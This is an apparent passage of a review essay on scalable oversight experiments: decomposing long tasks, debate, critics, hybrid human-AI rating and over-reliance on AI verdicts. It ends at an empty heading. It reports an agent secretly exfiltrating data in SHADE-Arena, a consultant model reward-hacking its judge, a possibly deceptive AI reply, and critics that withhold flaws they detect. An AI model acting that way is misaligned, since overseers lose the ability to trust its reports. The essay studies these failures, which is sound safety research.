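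The 69% combines very different results for true and false claims. The method accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. An overseer like this would reject nearly all bad work, but also most good work. That is a serious weakness for training, because the model would often get the same verdict whether it had done well or badly.

Even 69% is probably too favourable, because Ought chose the method's two settings after seeing the results. These settings determine whose estimate counts when judges disagree about a step and how high that estimate must be. Three other choices of settings gave accuracies of 55%, 59% and 67%. With only 49 claims, chance alone could also move the figure by about 13 percentage points in either direction.

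The experiment used about 32 judgements per claim. The reviews were a page long, perhaps 5,000 characters, which takes around five minutes to read. If each judgement took a minute, the judges together would have spent about half an hour on a claim that one person could check much faster. The experiment shows that people can get some information from judging steps in isolation, but not that this saves time or stays accurate when the work takes hours.

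### A novel in 200 pieces

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used a much longer task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained a model based on GPT-3 to summarize whole books, mostly novels, averaging more than 100,000 words. Raters gave nearly all the training feedback without reading the books.

A fixed program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens (roughly 450 words), preferring chapter ends and other natural breaks. The model summarized each passage. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarized each group. At higher levels, the program joined up to eight summaries at a time, until only one was left. An average book had about 200 passages and 20 summaries at the next level, which implies about three at the level after that and one at the top. Because a passage from the middle of a novel can make little sense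 alone, the model also received as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit in its input.

At the lowest level, a rater read a passage and summaries of the text before it, then wrote a summary or chose the better of two written by the model. At higher levels, raters did the same with joined summaries instead of the book's text. Wu and colleagues told raters to judge each summary only against the text the model had been given, even when that text consisted of summaries. The researchers trained a reward model on the raters' choices and rewarded each summary separately.

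Reading a whole book took a rater more than 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took more than an hour on top of that. That is over 50 times as long as one of the divided tasks. At the lowest level, reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes and comparing two summaries took 1.5 minutes. When raters made three comparisons per passage, the average fell to 1.8 minutes per comparison, including the reading.

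This saving applies to a single piece of feedback, not to checking a whole book. The method produces about 224 summaries for an average book. If a rater made one comparison for each, and comparisons at the higher levels took no longer than those at the lowest, checking the book would take about 15 hours, longer than reading it. The method saved time because raters judged only a sample of the summaries, and the model applied what it learned to the others.

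The sample could be very small. In one version, raters gave feedback only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the summary that joined them, about a twentieth of an average book. The resulting model summarized full books about as well as models trained on feedback from every level. This gives some support to the hope that a model can apply feedback on short work to long work. The estimate that 1,000 long samples might be enough relied on the same hope.

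### How good the summaries were

To test the finished summaries, Wu and colleagues took 40 popular books published in 2020, none of which the model had seen in training. Two people read each book, each wrote a summary, and then they rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, which is similar to the average score for human-written summaries, according to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021). Over 15% got a 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones.

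These ratings measure the quality of the summaries, not the accuracy of the feedback that trained the model. To measure that accuracy, Wu and colleagues could have shown the same two book summaries to someone who had read the book and to a rater who had seen only the summaries from the level below, then counted how often they chose the same one. People who had read the books agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time about which of two model summaries was better. Raters who hadn't read the books would probably not have agreed with them more often than that, so the figure might have been near 80% even if dividing the task had made the feedback no less accurate.

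### Errors near the top of the tree

Raters compared the summaries at each level with their direct input. At every level, these summaries got much higher ratings than full-book summaries got from people who had read the books. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors building up from one level to the next. Suppose a summary near the bottom names the wrong character as the murderer. A higher summary that repeats the mistake is faithful to its input, so under the instructions a rater should mark it as accurate. Mistakes about who did what were among the most frequent and serious problems raters found in the finished summaries.

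Raters' judgments also seem to have become less reliable at higher levels. Raters agreed with each other less when they found the input summaries less coherent, and the quality of these inputs fell towards the top. When two raters choose differently, at least one of them disagrees with any reference verdict, though disagreement isn't the same as error.

This may partly explain why feedback from every level brought no improvement over feedback on the opening of each book. The last large model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suggest poor inputs and unreliable comparisons at higher levels as one possible cause and too little tuning as another, and they could not rule out a programming bug.

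The researchers would have preferred to let raters check the book whenever summaries were confusing or contradicted each other, which might have kept some errors out of the higher-level summaries. They chose the simpler design mainly because their model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Newer models can read far more, so that obstacle has largely disappeared. But raters who often went back to the book would save less time, and they would have no reason to check it when a mistake read smoothly and agreed with the other summaries.

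### An auditor for each subtask

An AI agent's work is often easier to inspect in parts than a novel is, because each subtask leaves changed files, running programs or test results. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this evidence to check long agent runs while they are in progress. One AI model, the manager, chooses a subtask and writes down what would count as completing it. An executor does the subtask without seeing the full log of earlier rounds. An auditor then inspects the computer without changing anything, and reports what the executor has completed and what is still missing. The manager can't inspect the computer itself, and may mark a requirement as completed only when the auditor's evidence supports this.

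The auditor sees the original task, the record of progress and the executor's report, but not the executor's reasoning or the log of its actions. It has to look for evidence in the files and programs instead of accepting the executor's account. In the simulated software company, an auditor that checked the list of chat accounts could have found the false "Alex Turner" without reading the 81 turns that followed.

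The executor gets up to 30 minutes per round and the auditor up to five, for at most 25 rounds. A full run could therefore include 12.5 hours of execution and about two hours of auditing, but these are limits on machine time, not measures of task length. One of the benchmarks, OSWorld 2.0, does include human completion times, with a median of about 1.6 hours for its desktop tasks.

With the model Qwen 3.7-Plus, the system completed 9 of the 108 OSWorld tasks, compared with 3 for the same model without it. With Claude Opus 4.7, it completed 12 of a subset of 34, compared with 7 without it. On WeaveBench, whose tasks combine work on screen with typed commands, Qwen's success rate rose from 52% to 81%.

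These results measure task success, not how often the auditor passed bad work or rejected good work. Ma and colleagues compared the whole system with an ordinary agent, so the fresh starts and the written record of progress could explain some of the improvement. The system also used more computing on two of the three benchmarks, including 3.6 times as many output tokens on OSWorld. On the third, Terminal-Bench 2.1, it used 24% fewer tokens and still raised the success rate from 70% to 77%, so extra computing can't be the whole explanation.

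One of their examples shows why the timing of a check can matter. An agent had to record the errors in a spreadsheet and then repair them. It scored 0.45 out of 1 when working in the ordinary way, because it changed the spreadsheet before it had finished recording the errors. With the new system, the manager listed the missing record as unfinished work, the next executor completed it before making the repair, and the score was 0.87. A check at the end could have found that the record was incomplete, but the agent would already have overwritten the original errors.

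All three roles normally used the same model, so a misunderstanding of the task could affect the work and the check in the same way. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long agent tasks, describes a related danger. If the step-by-step signals used to train and evaluate an agent share a mistaken idea of progress, the agent can score better in both training and evaluation without doing better work. Having the auditor look at the actual files reduces this danger for facts such as whether a test passes, but it helps less with judging whether a passing test means the customer will be satisfied.

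### What gets lost when a task is cut up

Judges can miss faults that remain visible after a task has been divided. Ought examined the 21 errors that its method made with one choice of settings. Nine were false claims that the method had accepted, and in eight of these, judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. One such claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed only that the reviewer was glad the film had spread, and he valued it for its artistic treatment of history. A careful judge could have noticed the gap from the claim and subclaims alone, so smaller steps or better instructions might help.

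Other faults go unnoticed because the context needed to spot them is elsewhere in the review. One false claim was that a film is about high-school activists. This fit the quotes, which described the characters as "rich kids" and "brats". The rest of the review made it clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but no short quote did. Ought attributes three of the nine accepted false claims to ambiguous or figurative evidence of this kind, and six of the 12 rejected true claims to ambiguous or indirect evidence. For example, a whole paragraph may convey that a film is good when no single sentence in it does.

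In total, short extracts may not have carried enough of the meaning in nine of the 21 errors. This is the most direct count in these experiments of faults visible only in the whole text, but it is rough because the numbers are small, most of the errors had several causes, and the researchers assigned the causes themselves.

The book summaries lost context in similar ways. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model had only the passage and described it as a marriage proposal. In a summary of the novel *Transcendent Kingdom*, Gifty's brother Buzz dies of a heroin overdose, and a paragraph later a basketball player called Nana does too. The human-written summary has only one such death, that of Gifty's brother Nana. Either paragraph could seem accurate to somebody who hadn't read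 the book.

Supplying earlier context can prevent some of these mistakes, but not all. In a detective story, a detail in chapter 2 may become important only in chapter 30, after the model has already left it out of the summary. A gradual build-up of resentment between two characters is even harder to capture, because each sign of it may be too small to mention. Wu and colleagues give both as cases where dividing the task may be fundamentally limiting. A contract can have the same problem if 200 clauses each favour the supplier slightly. A lawyer checking one clause would have no reason to object, and a summary might leave out the small differences that add up.

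It seems to help to tell everyone who works on a part what the whole task is for. In a small test, Wu and colleagues added a question about the book to every summarizing task, so that the model would look for relevant details from the start. They judged that the final text correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 when the model wrote ordinary summaries. A lawyer could likewise ask for anything that affects the warranty, which would give the assistant reading page 40 a reason to report an odd definition. But each new question requires another pass through the whole text, and the lawyer has to think to ask about the warranty.

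## Experiments with human judges helped by debate or critique

Debate and critique both try to give a human judge an opponent who gains by pointing out problems the judge may not think to ask about. Researchers have tested these methods with people judging answers about stories, summaries, computer code and factual claims. How much the methods helped depended heavily on what the judges could find out for themselves.

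### Judging answers about an unread story

Many debate experiments use QuALITY, a reading test with long passages and multiple-choice questions. Most passages are science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words, which take roughly 20 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In the usual design, two debaters read the story and argue for different answers. The judge sees their arguments and quotations from the story, but not the story itself.

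Hiding the story from the judges simulates a lack of time. A lawyer with one hour can't read a 3,000-page contract, so they depend on others to tell them what most of it says. The reference verdict is also easy to get, because other people can read the story and answer the question.

The judge in this design can't read the paragraphs around a quotation, whereas the lawyer can turn to page 2,100 and read them. In other ways the judge's work is easier. Most people understand a sentence from a story immediately, but a lawyer may need a day to work out what a clause does. Judging also takes no foresight, because the answer is already in the text. The text the judge can't see would take only 20 minutes to read, so the design imitates a shortage of time without including any long work.

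### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

Two early experiments let judges look at the story briefly instead of hiding it. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large if that answer was wrong.

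The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who chose between two answers and had 90 seconds to search the story. They were right 63–70% of the time with the story alone, 72–74% when they also had the quotations, and 68–72% when they had the story, quotations and arguments. The ranges reflect different ways of selecting the incorrect option. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further.

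Time pressure doesn't explain this well. The median judge finished in 69 seconds with the story alone and in under a minute with quotations, and a pilot found almost no difference between limits of 60 and 120 seconds. Mistrust may partly explain it, since nearly a quarter of surveyed workers said they had decided to ignore the arguments. Those who did read them may have been swayed by length. Every ten extra words in an argument raised the chance that a judge chose its answer by about 1.2 percentage points, though arguments for right answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones. Reward models show a similar bias toward length.

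The two writers had never replied to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. With only the story and quotations, the judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time and wrongly about 17% of the time, and abstained on the rest. They were correct 72.8% of the time when they also saw arguments, and 72.2% when they saw counter-arguments too. Wrong answers rose to between 20% and 21% in both cases. None of these differences was statistically significant.

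Parrish and colleagues then changed the scoring so that judges could expect to score higher by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. The share of wrong answers fell to between 13% and 14%, with or without arguments. Poorly written arguments are unlikely to explain the null result. Two people rated a sample of the arguments from 1 to 10, and the average was above 7, with higher ratings for arguments supporting correct answers.

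### Debates about a hidden story

Debate did better once researchers hid the story completely. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) had people argue over several rounds before a judge who could ask questions. They compared this with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were 68% as long as the consultancies.

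*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were 88% accurate with debate and 60% accurate with neither the story nor any arguments. Language model judges were 76% and 48% accurate, respectively. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. This matters because training a debater to win makes it more persuasive whether or not it is right.

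The 28-point gain for human judges is hard to compare with the much smaller gains in earlier experiments because the judges had different starting points. Judges with quotations and a few minutes to search the story were already right about three quarters of the time, while almost any information about the story would have helped judges who knew only the question. The comparison with consultancy is a better measure of what the opponent adds, because both groups of judges hear from somebody who has read the story. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, that difference was 10 points.

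Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, similarly conclude from this research that debate helps when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, and does little when the judge can find it out too. Extra rounds are a weaker explanation for the difference in results. Besides the null result with counter-arguments, judges in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. More skilled debaters or more attentive judges could also account for some of the difference, since no experiment changed only one of these factors at a time.

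Real oversight of long work lies somewhere between the two designs. A lawyer can search a contract, much as the crowdworkers could search the story for 90 seconds. That was about 7.5% of the time needed to read the story, equivalent to about 11 hours for a contract that takes 150 hours to read. On that comparison, the lawyer should ask for quotations and skip the arguments. But a quick search works well when the answer is in one place, as it often is in a story, and badly when a definition on page 40 cancels a warranty on page 2,100. An opponent who explains that connection might help a lot.

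### Critics that look for flaws

A critic points out faults in a piece of work without having to argue for an alternative. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but there were signs that even large models can detect flaws that they leave out of their critiques. The absence of criticism is therefore only weak evidence that a piece of work is sound.

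*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) tested CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. CriticGPT caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, and raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, but reported fewer nonexistent ones. The human reviewers therefore helped mainly by removing false alarms.

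False alarms are likely to become a bigger problem as the work gets longer. Suppose a critic invents a fault in 5% of the sound sections it reads. A sound contract with 16 sections then has a 56% chance of getting at least one false objection, and one with 200 sections will get about ten. A lawyer who rejects any contract with an objection would reject nearly all long ones, and one who investigates each objection would need more judging time as the contract grows, even if nothing is wrong with it. Neither critique experiment measured how the rate of invented faults changes with the length of the work.

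### Dividing cases between people and an AI rater

In assistance, a person gives the verdict with help from an AI system, such as a critic. The alternative is hybridisation, in which a rule picks either the human verdict or an AI rater's for each case. The goal of both is complementarity, meaning that the combination is more accurate than either people or the AI alone.

Jain and colleagues tested both on fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users and asked whether each was accurate. The reference verdict was the majority view of three trained fact-checkers. The AI rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. Its final verdict was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that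 reached that verdict.

The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 people in the first round, whom the researchers had not selected for fact-checking skill, were right on 75.1% when working alone. They rated about 25 sentences an hour. Taking the majority verdict of several people raised accuracy to 80.6%, although an appendix gives 84.7%.

People were more accurate than the AI rater on the sentences it was unsure about. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human verdict for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall, 1.6 points higher than the AI alone. The gain is small because the human advantage of about 11 points applied to only 15% of the sentences.

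Even human raters who made no mistakes could not have raised overall accuracy above about 93.5%, because under this rule they would not see sentences where the AI rater's confidence was above 0.62. About 125 of the AI rater's roughly 236 mistakes were on those sentences. Jain and colleagues also chose the cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

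### Evidence helps more than verdicts

The next experiment gave raters different amounts of help with the 280 uncertain sentences. Nine groups saw different combinations of the AI rater's search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence, or a debate between two of its outputs. A tenth group had no help. Each group had about 72 people.

Unaided raters were right 67.3% of the time. (A chart in the paper shows 69.3%, but only the lower figure fits the paper's breakdown of the results.) Search results with selected quotations raised this to 73.3%, and no other form of help made a statistically significant difference. Raters who saw the debate were right 64.9% of the time. The debate had a single round, the model had no training in arguing both sides, and raters had twice as much text to read as with the next longest form of help. They may have ignored the debate, as many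 of the crowdworkers had ignored the arguments about stories.

Seeing the AI rater's reasoning and verdict didn't help human raters because the gains when the AI was right and the losses when it was wrong nearly cancelled out. When the AI was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71% for unaided raters. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy works out at about 45%, compared with 62% unaided. Jain and colleagues use the term "over-reliance" when people do worse with a mistaken assistant than they would alone. Raters who saw only search results and quotations were right 79% of the time when the AI was right, and did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

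To get enough ratings for a majority vote, the researchers then gave the evidence to 264 people, including some who had taken part before. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time on the uncertain sentences, and the majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. Adding people therefore helped more than adding the evidence had. Combining the majority votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, the best result in the study.

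Practice probably accounts for some of that result. In a final round with more experienced raters, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Hybridisation still beat the AI alone, but the evidence no longer made a real difference, with accuracy at 90.3% when raters had no help and 90.5% when they had the evidence. On the uncertain sentences, raters who saw everything, including the verdict and the confidence score, did significantly worse than unaided ones (70.0% versus 74.1%). An overseer who judges the same kind of work for months may stop benefiting from an assistant that helped at first.

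### The same idea on more kinds of work

Later studies tried the same approach on a wider range of tasks and found smaller gains. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including expert science questions, web searches, QuALITY and conversations in which someone might be lying. The AI rater, GPT-5-mini, was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and hybridisation raised this to 69.3%.

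There was little to gain, because people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were. On QuALITY, a reading test once used to represent work a model could explain to a person, the majority answer of unaided people was right 61% of the time, compared with 81% for the AI.

Xu and colleagues also tried assistance on 191 questions where the AI was least confident. Showing people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. About two thirds of the gain came from questions where the AI was right, and the gain on questions where it was wrong was not statistically significant. Another method divided each question into subtasks and sent the uncertain ones to people. It raised accuracy by 25 points on QuALITY, in a sample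 of at most 30 questions, but did not improve accuracy on detecting deception. The deception subtasks covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was acting deceptively.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study so far, and its results are the most sobering. In it, 416 people made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. They judged, for example, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, whether an AI's message was deceptive and which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people rated each item under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's verdict.

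Unaided groups were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have been right on 78.0%. Such a rule would have gained less from pairing Sonnet with Gemini 3 Flash, because the two models' mistakes overlapped more.

Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet gave its three most likely answers in random order, each with a short reason and no confidence score. In the other, Gemini split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the subtasks, but the raters' mistakes became much more like the AI's. The table compares these results with the fact-checking ones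 and includes some figures calculated from the published totals.

| Study and help | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, no help | 71% | 62% |
| Evidence only | 79% | 64% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% |
| Shi and colleagues, no help, compared with Sonnet | 76% | 37% |
| Three candidate answers from Sonnet | 84% | 21% |
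| No help, compared with Gemini | 78% | 36% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 89% | 22% |

When people were shown Sonnet's candidate answers, the share of items on which they could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7%. Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but the list also included the right one, only 11% of those who chose from the list picked the right answer. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet favoured, so either its reasons must have been persuasive or the mistake must have been a natural one to make.

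One of the deception questions shows how this can happen. A user asked which of several statements about eating disorders fitted their demographic group, and the AI answered as if the user were male. When the user asked about this directly, the AI replied that it had no information about their gender. Each message looks harmless on its own, but all three unaided raters called the reply deceptive. Sonnet's explanation was that the reply was truthful, because an AI doesn't know a user's gender. Two of the three assisted raters agreed, even though the two messages took less than a minute to read.

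Hybridisation did not recover the accuracy lost with assistance. Shi and colleagues evaluated 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and kinds of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination with hindsight, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The best rule for Sonnet and unaided raters reached 68.0% across the test items, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. A perfect rule would have reached 79.1%.

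These comparisons have weaknesses. The records don't show whether the researchers assigned people to the conditions at random. The two kinds of help came from different models, and neither assistant could search the web, which probably explains why the candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on questions that required searching. In an early version of the data, one dataset had about seven unaided raters per question and three assisted ones, and this imbalance alone reversed the apparent effect of the help until the researchers corrected it. But two teams using different models and tasks found that people copy an AI's mistakes when they see its conclusions, so that finding doesn't depend on any one of these faults.

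### From minutes to days

In these experiments, fact-checkers spent a few minutes on each sentence, and debate judges decided questions about stories that take 20 minutes to read. The researchers varied what judges could see, what help they had and sometimes how long they could take, but they didn't give the same judges the same help on tasks of increasing length. Each experiment therefore provides roughly one point on the curve of accuracy against task length, and finding the range of lengths over which judges stay accurate requires several.

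Results from different experiments don't show how accuracy changes with length. Human judges reached 88% accuracy on stories of 5,000 words and 75% on single sentences, but the questions, the judges and the help they received all differed, so the comparison doesn't show that longer material is easier to judge.

The tasks are short partly because long ones are hard to score. Jain and colleagues checked single sentences instead of whole answers because good reference verdicts were easier to collect that way. Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate, and dropped one partly because its complexity caused long delays in the human ratings. These choices are sensible, but they exclude the kind of work that most needs amplified oversight.

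The closest these studies come to long tasks is a set of 106 transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a test in which an AI agent may be carrying out a hidden harmful task alongside its assigned one. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, unaided groups judged about 61% of the transcripts correctly. With subtasks from Gemini they reached 72%, the same as Gemini alone. In Xu and colleagues' study, the majority verdict of unaided people was right on only 42% of 64 such transcripts. The reference verdicts are also doubtful. Shi and colleagues read one transcript on which assisted raters had apparently trusted the AI too much, and found that the agent really had smuggled out data. The label seemed to record whether the hidden task had succeeded, not whether the agent had behaved suspiciously.

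Some of the findings probably carry over to tasks that take days. Over-reliance is likely to get worse, because if people adopt an AI's mistaken verdict when they could look up the facts in four minutes, they have even more reason to adopt it when checking would take four days. Showing people the evidence without the AI's verdict may still help if a few quotations can settle the question. Nobody has measured either effect on tasks that long.

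Hybridisation could save the most on long tasks, because human time is so expensive there. The earlier budget of $2,000,000 paid for ten hours of expert time on each of 1,000 samples. If an AI rater could handle 85% of them, the same money would pay for about 67 hours on each of the remaining 150, which is enough to review more than a week of work in detail. But this only works if the AI's confidence drops when it misjudges a long task. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI rater judged only one sentence at a time, and it was still confident in more than half of the judgments it got wrong.

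## Experiments with AI models as judges

Experiments with human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers use AI models as judges instead. Usually a weaker model judges a stronger one, standing in for a person who judges an AI system more capable than they are. Researchers can change the gap in ability by choosing different models, and they can repeat a test thousands of times while changing one detail. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues made about five million calls to large language models (LLMs) for *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024).

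An AI model is an imperfect substitute for a human judge. It can read a 5,000-word story in seconds, so it doesn't reproduce a lawyer's shortage of time. It may also share the debaters' blind spots, since Shi and colleagues found more overlap between two models' mistakes than between a model's mistakes and those of a group of people. Some models agree too readily with whoever is arguing. Others prefer whichever answer comes first, or favour text from their own model family. Developers mostly train models to answer questions, so judging a debate may be unfamiliar to them.

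### Nine sets of questions

Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and gave each question two possible answers. In three datasets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, as in the QuALITY experiments. In the other six, which included school mathematics, formal logic and expert science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were instances of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B.

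Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. But consultancy is an easier baseline to beat than a judge answering alone, because in this design the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

When the article was hidden, debate beat this baseline for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, but all four judges did even better when they could read the article themselves. Debate is a poor substitute for reading the material when the judge can do so, at least for articles of this length.

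When the judge already had the same material as the debaters, the results were mixed and gave only weak evidence that debate helps. Debate made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate than they were when answering alone. It modestly helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037; a difference at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if debate had no effect), and the result for Gemini 1.0 Pro was not statistically significant.

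Judges erred partly because they failed to use good objections. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly and traced 11 of the errors to the judge's own faulty logic. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument.

The experiments also tested a model arguing for the answer it believes. On the text questions without an article, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would score 84% without catching any mistakes. Judges were about as easily convinced by a single consultant when it was wrong as when it was right, so training on their verdicts would tend to reinforce the model's existing mistakes. With an opponent, judges caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones.

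### Training models to win debates

Kenton and colleagues only prompted models to debate, whereas Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained them to debate in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debater was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and only it could read the story. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had trained on human verdicts from earlier debates.

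The debater argued against a copy of itself. At each of its turns it wrote two speeches, and the researchers let the debate continue from both. The judge's final confidence in the debater's answer was the reward, and training made the speech that earned the higher reward more likely. This process never used the correct answers, which matters because developers won't have them for the work they most need help judging.

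After training, the debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points on a test set of 433 questions. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge produced no such improvement.

The debater and the consultant learned different habits from training. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before training. The consultant quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o judge (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultant seems to have learned what worked on one judge, which is an early form of reward hacking.

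Most of debate's advantage came from showing the judge both sides. Accuracy was 68% with a single consultant and 77% with debate. It reached 75% when the judge saw speeches from two consultants who had never read each other's arguments, so everything else that debate adds, including refutation, accounted for only two points.

### When a critic helps

The proofs depend on an opponent who can find a flaw and a judge who can recognise it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested these conditions on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles about patterns in grids. A program can check the answers, so the reference verdicts are fairly reliable.

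One model, the proposer, wrote a solution and defended it. A critic, another copy of the same model, decided whether it agreed and argued for its view. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the one-sided comparison, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Both models argued only for positions they had chosen, so the one-sided version is a fairer comparison than ordinary consultancy.

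The table gives the gain from debate in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution for itself, based on a review of transcripts.

| Debater and judge | Problems | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, one-sided | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
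| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without testing them. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so it isn't possible to tell from only five pairs how much each one matters. The size of the gain also depended on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

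In the three pairs where debate helped, most of the benefit came from rejecting bad work. Judges approved incorrect solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This pattern is much better for training than that of Ought's film-review method, which rejected nearly all false claims but also more than half of the true ones.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives an example of how a critic can help. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program only rejected sums below n. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample cases and approved the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and suggested trying n = 3 and s = 3. The judge could easily confirm that the minimum for three nodes is 5, so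 the program was wrong not to reject 3.

In another case, the critic correctly said that a program failed when n = 0. The judge didn't trace what the program did with that input. It wrote a table of checks that included a special case for n = 0, which the program didn't have, and confidently dismissed the objection.

Rebuttals made almost no difference. In the pairs where debate helped, judges who saw only the critic's opening message reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94–99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round and three. This doesn't refute the proofs, in which each round narrows a dispute about a very large piece of work. A critic of a short program can immediately point to an input that makes it fail, so later rounds add little. Rebuttals might matter more for a month of work, but these experiments can't show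 whether they do.

The harder tasks Elasky and colleagues have in mind are long agent work, research proposals and experimental plans. They began with code and logic because they could check whether the verdicts were right. They plan to test debates about coding agents' transcripts, where a critic would look for undocumented edits, cover-ups and inconsistencies that seem harmless at any single step.

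A pilot with mathematics problems revealed a difficulty that may also arise in long tasks. Models often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps, so a critic could correctly refute the reasoning and lead the judge to reject a correct answer. In a long task, an agent can make a mistake at hour two and fix it at hour five. The critic would then have to show that the mistake still affects the result.

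### A wider gap in ability

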